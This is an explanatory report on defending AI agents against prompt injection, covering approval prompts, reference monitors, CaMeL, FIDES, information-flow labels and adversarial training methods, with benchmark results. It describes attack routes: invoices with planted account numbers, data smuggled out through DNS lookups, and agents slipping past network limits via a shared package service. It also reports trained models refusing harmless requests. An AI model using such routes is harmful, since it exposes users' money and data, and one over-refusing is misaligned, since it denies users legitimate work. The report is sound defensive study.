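An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent reads untrusted text, has access to sensitive data and can send that data out. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise companies not to give one agent all three capabilities. The advice is widely known as the *Rule of Two*, because an agent may have any two of them. In a broader version, the third capability is taking any consequential outside action, such as making a payment.

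The invoice agent breaks this rule because it reads strangers' emails, has access to the company's money and makes payments. To comply, the company could let the agent draft payments and have an employee send them. This would remove the third capability, but the agent would save much less labour.

The rule's main advantage is that a designer can apply it from a list of the agent's tools, without knowing anything about the model. But it is crude, because an agent that reads outside emails and company records but can't send anything may still give its user a false summary that leads the user to make the wrong payment.

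### Asking a person

Some decisions don't fit a fixed rule, so the policy refers them to a person. The harness pauses the agent, shows the person a request, and runs the action only if they approve. For a payment, the request should show the payee, the amount and whether the account matches the supplier records. Trusted code should write the request from the actual tool call. If the model writes the request, an attacker who has redirected the model can make a theft look like a routine bill.

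Many approval requests don't make clear what the user is permitting. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a command to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is in the script.

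People also approve requests without reading them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these answers are self-reported, people are probably less careful than the figures suggest.

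Usage data also suggest this. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, though most requests are presumably harmless. In a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also making the case for its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. That reviewer is a model, so it can't give the guarantee that a fixed rule gives.

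People without a software background did better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. They supervised an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones, or about 32% if a fairly harmless call to an airport is excluded. No attacker was involved, and the approval requests described each action in plain language, which may explain some of the difference from Anthropic's result.

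Approval probably works best when requests are rare, clear and about something important. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of individual requests, though many of the plan rejections may be about quality, not safety.

Human review should be backed by a monitor, even when the reviewer is attentive. If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests, an attacker who controls the model and can make twenty has an 88% chance of getting at least one approved, assuming the decisions are independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulates such an attacker. With human review and no monitor, the attacker carried out a severe action in every run under the default assumptions.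 The paper recommends a fixed limit on approval requests, after which the harness refuses automatically.

### Policies that are too broad or too narrow

A policy can fail because it allows too much. The makers of Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for one that tests whether a server is reachable. That command looks up the server's name, where an attacker could hide stolen keys. Users loosen their policies too. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which in practice permits nearly anything. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests approval designs on AgentDojo's Slack application. Some attacks still succeeded against the stricter designs, and the paper traces them to web requests that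 the policy allowed without approval.

A narrow policy is easier to write for the invoice agent than for a general assistant. If a user asks an assistant to arrange a trip, nobody can list in advance every website and file it will need. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare its permissions once, but users describe an agent's task in ordinary language, and the task may change halfway through. A model could translate the request into a policy, but no known method guarantees a correct translation.

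Users may not want to decide in advance what an agent can do. Yan asked 35 participants to write standing rules for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found none that fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement without a model. The five commercial agents they tried mostly relied on frequent permission requests or on automatic review that users could barely inspect or control.

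### Bugs, lost usefulness and permitted harm

The enforcement code can also be wrong. Aljumaily and colleagues built four monitors of increasing strictness and tested them against 33 variants of harmful tool calls. Some variants added a recipient to an email, and others used a web address that resembled an approved one.

| What the monitor checks | Harmful variants allowed, out of 33 | Harmless tasks completed |
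|---|---|---|
| Only which tool the agent calls | 27 | 98% |
| The call's details, with simple checks | 18 | 96% |
| The call's details, with careful checks | 6 | 98% |
| Whether the call fits the current task, plus a rule on confidential data | 1 | 98% |

All four are reference monitors, but the weakest stopped only six of the variants. Gaps can also exist outside the monitor. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, agents got around network limits through a shared service for software packages.

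The researchers also ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, behind the strictest monitor. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attack runs, but the monitor let it through in only 1.3% and 7.7%. These were static attacks in a test environment of only 13 tasks, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the monitor would stop a determined attacker.

The simulated agent completed every harmless task with no defence and 96% to 98% of them with a monitor, so the loss of usefulness looks small. But the researchers assumed that 5% of legitimate actions would fall outside the policy, and the rate might be much higher for a general assistant. The limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Human approval takes time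 too. Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about eight seconds each, and completed 94% of the actions the user wanted.

Some harm remains even when the policy is sensible and the code is correct, because an attacker can misuse actions that the task requires. When Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a model entirely under an attacker's control, the strictest monitor blocked every severe action, but the attacker still did some harm in 23% of runs. The agent wrote a false report to a file it was allowed to write, or put a phishing link in an email it was allowed to send. The average harm score was 0.69 out of 10, compared with 10 for no defence. But the score is based on the tool used, not the content, so a false report scores 3 even if someone relies on it to make a large payment. Stricter checks on recipients and file names wouldn't prevent these attacks, because both are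 already correct.

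## Keeping untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions

A reference monitor compares a proposed payment with its rules, but the proposal looks the same whether it came from the user's request or from a sentence hidden in an invoice. The designs in this section therefore fix what the agent will do before untrusted text can affect it. They also record where each piece of data came from, so that a rule can forbid payments to account numbers taken from emails.

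### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Simon Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant between two language models. The *privileged* model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, moves data between them.

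Suppose the user wants a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and notifies the privileged model only that VAR2 is ready. Finally, the privileged model outputs a command to display VAR2. An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which calls the tools. Willison allows the controller to pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if ordinary code can confirm that it is one of a few fixed options, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice".

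Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection, and users can still paste an attacker's text into their own requests.

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another flaw. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, so an attacker who can edit them can make it return a different one. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though it never read the attacker's text. An account number planted in an invoice would work the same way.

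### CaMeL

DeepMind's solution is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which its researchers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it turns a request into a program and checks the program's data as it runs. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

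```
email   = find_email(sender="the supplier", received="today")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model(email, "account number and amount")
make_payment(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

1. *Plan.* The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes the program, in a restricted version of the Python programming language.
2. *Run.* An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
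3. *Extract.* At the second line, the quarantined model reads the email and returns an account number and an amount in a fixed format.
4. *Tag.* The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe them, the tags record which sources a value came from and who may read it. The account number inherits the email's tags.
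5. *Check.* Before the payment, a policy function examines the tool, the values and their tags, and either allows or denies the call. The system can then ask the user about a call that the policy doesn't allow.

If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, the agent does not forward it, because the program has no line that forwards mail. If the invoice contains an instruction to pay a different account, the quarantined model may return the false account number, but the check in step 5 can stop the payment.

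The quarantined model can also be smaller than the planner, since extracting data is easier than writing a program. It might run on the user's computer, in which case the company that hosts the planner never receives the user's emails.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

CaMeL's tags are a form of *information-flow control*, which labels data by source and sensitivity and uses the labels to restrict where the data may go. The idea dates from the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapt it to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

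The simplest version has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The user's request is trusted and a stranger's email is untrusted. When the system computes a new value from old ones, the result is untrusted if any of its sources is. With ⊔ as the symbol for combining labels, the rule is

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

Nobody can reliably trace which parts of a language model's input affected its output, so the output gets the combined label of the whole input. In an ordinary agent, one email therefore makes every later decision untrusted. The two-model design keeps the planner's input trusted by storing the email outside it.

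Before each tool call, a policy compares the labels with what the tool requires. A payment might require both a trusted decision to pay and a trusted account number, while a search might require neither.

A second set of labels protects secrets by listing who may read each value. Text based on two documents may go only to people allowed to read both. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose agent reads an email from Priya with unpublished sales figures and another from Marco. Only Alex may read both emails, so the agent may not send Marco a reply based on both without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could send the reply without asking.

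### Which payments go through

Suppose the payment tool requires a trusted account number.

| Payment | Source of account number | Source of amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice with a planted account number | Email (U) | Email (U) | Stopped |
| Genuine invoice, number copied from it | Email (U) | Email (U) | Stopped |
| Genuine invoice, number looked up | Supplier records (T) | Email (U) | Allowed, unless the amount must be trusted too |
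| Genuine invoice, number looked up | Supplier records (T) | User's request (T) | Allowed |

The first two payments have identical labels, so no rule based on labels alone can stop one and allow the other. The system therefore also holds the first invoice from any new supplier, and the first one after a supplier changes banks, until a person updates the records.

The amount is harder to protect because it usually comes from the invoice. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a policy that forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted data. Under that policy, the invoice agent could pay only amounts entered by the user or supplied by a trusted system, such as a purchase order database. A looser policy might accept an amount from the email up to a limit, but an attacker could then use a forged invoice to overcharge the company up to that limit.

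Looking up the account number doesn't always help either. If the user names the supplier, the result is trusted. But if the user asks the agent to pay every invoice that arrived today, the suppliers' names come from the emails. Account numbers looked up with those names are also untrusted under the combining rule, so the policy stops every payment.

### FIDES and restricted answers

FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues, can avoid the last problem. CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance, but FIDES's planner chooses one step at a time and can use some information from the data. FIDES hides a tool's result only if that result would make the planner's input less trusted or more secret, so the planner still receives harmless parts, such as a trusted date.

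The planner can also ask the quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into a stored value, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker can change a yes to a no or supply a false time, but can't fit a new instruction to the planner into a yes or no.

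The label records the answer's type as well as its source, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text. For the day's invoices, the quarantined model could choose only from the list of known suppliers. A malicious email might still cause a payment to the wrong supplier on the list, but never to the attacker's account.

### Six design patterns

Many agents don't need a full information-flow system. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

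| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Very little through outside data, though the agent can do only what is on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and other code or another model combines the answers | Get their own document misclassified |
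| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | Supply false values |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change content that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first action, but not the reply |

The paper illustrates map-reduce with an agent that finds this month's invoices among a company's files and emails them to the accounts department. A model reads each file separately and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included in the email, but could have done the same with an ordinary invoice.

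For an email and calendar assistant, the researchers recommend plan-then-execute, dual LLM or code-then-execute. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be able to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they ask developers to give up some generality. This seems reasonable for an invoice agent, whose job is already narrow.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and an ordinary agent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, each with and without policy checks. The table shows the percentage of user tasks each completed when nobody attacked, and the number of successful attacks in separate tests.

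| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Policy checks stopped the attacks in both designs, and they reduced task completion less with FIDES. Full protection still lowered task completion from about 84% to 50%, averaged over the four applications with equal weight. Without the checks, some attacks succeeded against FIDES because its planner could choose to read the hidden text.

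The agent did badly in banking because 44% of the tasks there depend on data that it finds along the way. Many require it to read a file and follow the instructions inside, such as paying a bill stored in a text file. Other failures came from model errors, such as GPT-4o confusing the names of stored values. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 made fewer of these errors and raised task completion in the travel application from 41% to 68%.

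The zeros mean only that no attack broke the policy. AgentDojo's own code counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks, but the researchers inspected them by hand and excluded them because the policy permitted the action or the attacker merely altered some text. They also labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a company has no list of the fields attackers will use.

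The attacks were static, which matters less here than for most defences. An attacker can fool the model more often by rewriting the injection, but this doesn't change the email's label.

Independent measurements of how many user tasks CaMeL completes vary widely. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 30%, though no attacks succeeded against it, while *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) found that it completed 60%. Part of the difference may come from the models used, since CaMeL's planner has to write a working program. *AgentSys* also presents a competing defence, so its researchers had less reason to tune CaMeL.

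### Added time and tokens

CaMeL is slow because the model may have to rewrite its program several times. *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 82 seconds per task on 200 AgentDojo cases, compared with 6 seconds for an undefended agent. In *AttriGuard* (2026), CaMeL raised the time from 11 to 165 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14 to 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B.

Estimates of the extra tokens differ more. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent on the median task with GPT-4o. *AttriGuard*'s averages imply about 11 times as many with Gemini and 4 times as many with Llama. A few tasks with many failed programs could raise an average without affecting the median. All three papers propose rival defences, but all report that CaMeL uses more resources than most alternatives. A company that pays a few dozen invoices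 a day could probably accept a wait of two or three minutes, but someone chatting with an assistant might not.

### Counting the approvals saved

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison is unfair to these designs because it assumes that an undefended agent may act freely. Real agents often ask a person before doing anything important, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action doesn't meet the policy.

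The researchers ran each agent on OpenAI's o3-mini and counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. An ordinary agent that asked before every important action needed 48 on average. Labels and policy checks reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19, with similar task completion. When no approvals were allowed, the ordinary agent completed 24% of tasks, FIDES 50%, and the researchers' system, Prudentia, 59%. Prudentia builds on FIDES by giving the planner the policies so that it can look for a plan that meets them.

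They also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and website, but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. However, the benchmark has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the planner to read what strangers wrote.

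These results assume that people approve harmless requests and stop harmful ones. In Anthropic's experiment (section 3), most people approved a plainly dangerous command. People might be more careful if they received fewer requests, but Kolluri and colleagues did not test that.

### What the designs guarantee

If the labels and the policy are right and the enforcing software has no bugs, untrusted text cannot trigger an action that the policy reserves for trusted decisions or supply a value that the policy requires to be trusted. This holds whatever the attacker writes and however the models respond. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a version of this guarantee for a small formal language that describes agents. In that language, changing untrusted data cannot change any value that tests as trusted.

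FIDES gives a weaker guarantee for secrets. It prevents the agent from copying a secret into a message to someone who is not allowed to read it, but an outsider may still learn something about the secret from what the agent does. For example, if the agent asks a supplier for more time only when the company's balance is low, the request reveals the low balance. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would mean blocking nearly every outgoing message once the agent had read anything secret.

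The designs also treat the user's request, the tools and the tool descriptions as trusted. If the user pastes an attacker's text into a request or an attacker rewrites a tool's description, the planner receives the attack directly.

### False content in permitted data

A hidden instruction can't make a planned email go to a different address, but it can change what the email says. If the user asks for a summary of today's messages, an instruction hidden in one of them can make the quarantined model leave out a deadline or return an empty summary. The system then delivers that summary as planned.

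A stricter policy could require the content to be trusted too, but this would forbid summaries of outside emails altogether. Restricting the answer to a number or a choice from a list reduces the scope for deception, although a false number can still cost money. Where an independent record exists, the system can check the answer against it, for example by comparing an invoice with the purchase order. Free text often has no such record, and none of the designs can determine whether a correctly labelled statement is true.

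### Wrong labels and policies

One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's bank password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions, because strangers write them, but treated the amounts as trusted. The model judged a large transaction suspicious without reading its description and changed the password, and the policy allowed the change. But anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so a stranger might be able to trigger the change in a real bank.

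Safer defaults would help when labels are missing. Microsoft suggests treating a tool's results as untrusted if the tool draws on the open internet, and as private if it requires a login. For policies, Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks CaMeL's program before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring someone to approve a payment before the agent makes it. A model checker examines every path through the program, and if one breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of it and can repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs. It also can't help if the rule itself is wrong.

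Labels can also be too restrictive. If a model reads ten documents and one is untrusted, the whole output becomes untrusted, even if that document did not affect it. Eventually nearly everything carries every label, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion. The paper suggests measuring how much each source affects the output, for example by removing the source and running the model again. This could unblock many legitimate actions, but the measurement is an estimate, and attackers would look for cases where it is wrong.

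### Tasks that take instructions from what the agent reads

Some users want the agent to follow instructions it finds, such as a to-do list in an email or the steps on a web page. The planner can't write a program for these steps in advance if it isn't allowed to read the document that contains them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends the approach to agents that operate a computer, calls this a fundamental limitation of strictly separating planning from data.

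One partial solution is to let the quarantined model choose among actions that the developer listed in advance, which works if the possible instructions are predictable. As another partial solution, FIDES can also show the untrusted text to the planner and then block important actions for the rest of the task, which is enough if the agent only has to report back.

Prudentia can instead ask the user to *endorse* the text, or declare it trusted. For an email with ten to-do items, the user then makes one decision rather than ten. But if the user overlooks an injection in it, the system treats the injection as trusted too, so endorsement suits short texts that a person will actually read.

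Digital signatures could reduce the number of such decisions. For example, an agent might accept instructions in signed documentation from a known software company, within limits set by a policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a signature proves only where a text came from, since a genuine author can still make mistakes or pass on an attacker's text.

### Use in real products

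In 2026, an author at the security company Sophos wrote in SC Media that no mainstream harness had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern, and named Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI among those that hadn't. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, is a partial exception. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in the framework, though developers have to switch it on and Microsoft describes it as experimental. When switched on, FIDES by default hides untrusted results from the main model and sends them to a quarantined one.

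GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, also has experimental support for labels, which users have to turn on. It tracks one label for the agent's whole input and so far enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools, not for other companies' services. GitHub's tool server can label text from public repositories as untrusted and text from private ones as trusted, but a private repository may well contain text that an employee copied from outside.

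Research prototypes have gone further. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), for example, extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, so that an injection in a database is still treated as untrusted when one agent passes it to another. In products, labelling every source correctly may be the harder part. If a developer forgets to label a tool in Agent Framework, the system treats everything the tool returns as trusted and public.

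## Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Few products use the designs in the previous section, so most agents still pass untrusted text to the same model that calls the tools. When such an agent reads a tampered invoice, the payment it proposes depends on how the model responds to the added text. Adversarial training adjusts the model's weights so that it outputs the right action despite such text.

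### Finding the worst input

The standard formula comes from research on image classifiers, models that name what is in a picture. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats training as two nested problems:

min_θ E [ max_{x ∈ C(x₀)} L(θ, x, y) ]

- *θ* stands for the model's weights.
- *x₀* is an original input, such as the user's request together with the genuine invoice, and *y* is the correct response to it, here a payment to the supplier.
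- *C*(*x₀*) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker could produce from *x₀*, and *x* is one of them.
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's response to *x* gets further from *y*.
- E is the average over all the training examples.

The inner step (max) keeps the weights fixed and searches the permitted inputs for the one with the highest loss. For the invoice agent, this might be the added sentence most likely to cause a payment to the wrong account. The outer step (min) then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that input. A different input may now have the highest loss, so the trainer has to search again.

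With images, the inner step is fairly easy. Pixel values vary smoothly, so the model's gradients show how to change each pixel to raise the loss. Text is harder because it consists of separate tokens, with nothing halfway between two words. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a common search method for text, may test up to 256,000 candidates to find one string of 20 tokens. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reports that this takes over half an hour per example. At that speed, attacking each of 19,000 training examples once would take about 9,500 hours of computing.

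The set of permitted attacks is also harder to define for text. Researchers usually limit an image attack to changes too small for a person to notice, but an attacker can write anything in an email, at any length. Automated search is also less reliable for text. Nasr and colleagues point out that human experts still routinely beat algorithms at attacking language models, whereas simple algorithms break image defences better than any person could. A trainer who relies on automated search may therefore miss the worst email.

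### Earlier results with images and Go

Adversarial training gave image classifiers limited protection. According to Nasr and colleagues, it has worked only when the trainer kept searching for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. Models trained on a fixed set of attacks failed quickly against attackers who adapted.

Programs that play the board game Go have had a similar problem. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to beat these programs by exploiting blind spots, without playing well themselves. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examines attempts to defend KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, against such attacks. After KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training, the original attacker never won. The researchers then trained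 that attacker further, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and it won 92% of games.

They also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but a new attacker won 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the program's computing power. The extra training helped somewhat, because attacking the program became harder when it had more time to search for moves. Still, most successful attacks were variations on one pattern that people can easily teach a novice to counter. Go has fixed rules and few legal moves per turn, so email is probably harder to defend.

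### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to rank its instructions by source (*The Instruction Hierarchy*, 2024). The system message, which the application's developer writes, ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs and, last, tool outputs. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

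Many lower-ranked instructions don't conflict with higher-ranked ones. If a developer sets up a car sales assistant and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the assistant should do so. If the user instructs it to sell a car for one dollar, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

The researchers built different training examples for instructions the model should follow and instructions it should ignore. For the first kind, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For the second kind, they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the instructions. They trained another model to write the injections for web search results.

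For simplicity, the researchers treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore. This is a sensible default for search results, but it doesn't work when a user wants the agent to work through a to-do list in an email.

They tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Protection against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks improved by over 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. However, the trained model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests, which the researchers expected to fix with more data. Chen and colleagues later tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had reportedly trained with the hierarchy, and found that a simple handwritten attack succeeded 1% of the time. They could not try the much stronger gradient-based attacks because they had no access to the model's weights.

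*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and uses a training loss that penalizes serious violations more heavily. Under such a loss, letting a tool output override the platform's safety rules counts as a worse failure than mishandling a conflict between two low-ranked sources.

### StruQ

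A ranking depends on markers that show where each piece of text came from, and an attacker may try to forge them. StruQ, short for "structured queries", addresses this for two kinds of text, instructions and data, by combining a filter in ordinary code with a specially trained model (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024). Sizhe Chen is also the first author of the papers on the two methods that followed, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign.

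The filter places the instruction and the data in separate sections, divided by reserved tokens. It deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of these tokens, and repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one forged token can join the halves of another.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a modified set of ordinary instructions and answers:

- Half of the examples stayed as they were, to preserve the model's usefulness.
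- In a quarter, the data also contained an instruction from another example.
- In the remaining quarter, the data contained a fake answer to the original task followed by a new instruction, as if the conversation had moved on.

The training target was always the answer to the original instruction. Examples without data stayed unchanged, since injections are placed in the data. This training takes little compute because it prepares every attack in advance instead of running the inner search of the min-max formula.

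The researchers tested StruQ on two small models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. In most of the tests, the injected instruction was to print a particular word.

| Attack | Llama, before and after | Mistral, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest handwritten attack | 96%, 1% | 96%, 2% |
| Attack text written by a language model | 97%, 9% | 100%, 36% |
| GCG | 97%, 58% | 99%, 56% |

The training had little effect on ordinary answers. A judge model preferred Llama's answers to those of a reference model 67.2% of the time before training and 67.6% afterwards. For Mistral, the rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%. But the models used no tools, so these results don't show whether an agent would still complete its tasks.

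### SecAlign

Chen and colleagues attribute StruQ's weakness to its training target, which raises the probability of the correct response but does not directly lower the probability of the response the attacker wants. In an image classifier with ten labels, raising one label's probability necessarily lowers the total probability of the other nine. A language model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens has *V*^*L* possible responses of length *L*, so the probability of the correct response can rise while that of the attacker's response falls very little.

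SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of responses, one to prefer and one to reject. A pair for the invoice agent could look like this:

- *Input x:* the user's request to pay this morning's invoice, followed by the invoice, which contains an added instruction to pay a different account.
- *Preferred response y⁺:* a call that pays the supplier's account.
- *Rejected response y⁻:* a call that pays the other account.

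The training uses *direct preference optimization*, a method developers often use to match a model's answers to human preferences. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives response *y* to input *x*, and π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy made before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how far the model's probabilities can move from those of the frozen copy.

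The two models are identical at the start, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correct payment and makes the attacker's payment a thousand times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.38. StruQ's loss would also fall, but only because the correct payment became more likely.

SecAlign's training pairs are harmless, and nobody has to write them by hand because the responses come from an existing set of instructions and answers. In one example, the user asks for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, and the data accompanying the request contains a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred response is the function, and the rejected one is an answer about dinosaurs.

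As in StruQ, fixed attacks replace the search for the worst input:

min_θ E [ L(θ, A(x₀), y) ],

where *A* adds a prepared injection to *x₀* and *y* stands for both responses. The researchers chose this because searching for attacks during training would have taken too long.

Despite these simple examples, SecAlign did well against the strongest attacks in the original tests. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, these attacks succeeded 89% of the time with no defence, 27% with StruQ and 1% with SecAlign. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 97%, 45% and 8%. Handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign, and the judge model's scores showed no loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Again, the tests involved short text tasks without tools.

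### Meta-SecAlign

When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied SecAlign to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the share of AgentDojo agent tasks it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. In one task, where the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, a model trained with every injection at the end of the data produced no output.

Because the injections in training always came last, the model learned the shortcut of ignoring the last instruction in its input. An AgentDojo run begins with several instructions from the developer, followed by the user's request, so the model ignored the request.

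Meta-SecAlign changes the training examples in two ways. It places about half of the injections at the beginning of the data, and it replaces the training set's answers, which came from an outdated model, with answers the model itself gave before training. The preferred response is the model's answer to the clean input, and the rejected response is its answer to the injected instruction alone. Using the model's own answers reduces weight changes unrelated to security, such as those from copying another model's style. The model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks with both changes and 15.5% with either one alone.

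| Llama 3.3 70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed without attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | 43.4% | 7.9% | 79.5% |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP web tasks completed without attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| WASP attack success | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| SEP attack success (text tasks without tools) | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
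| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 50.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

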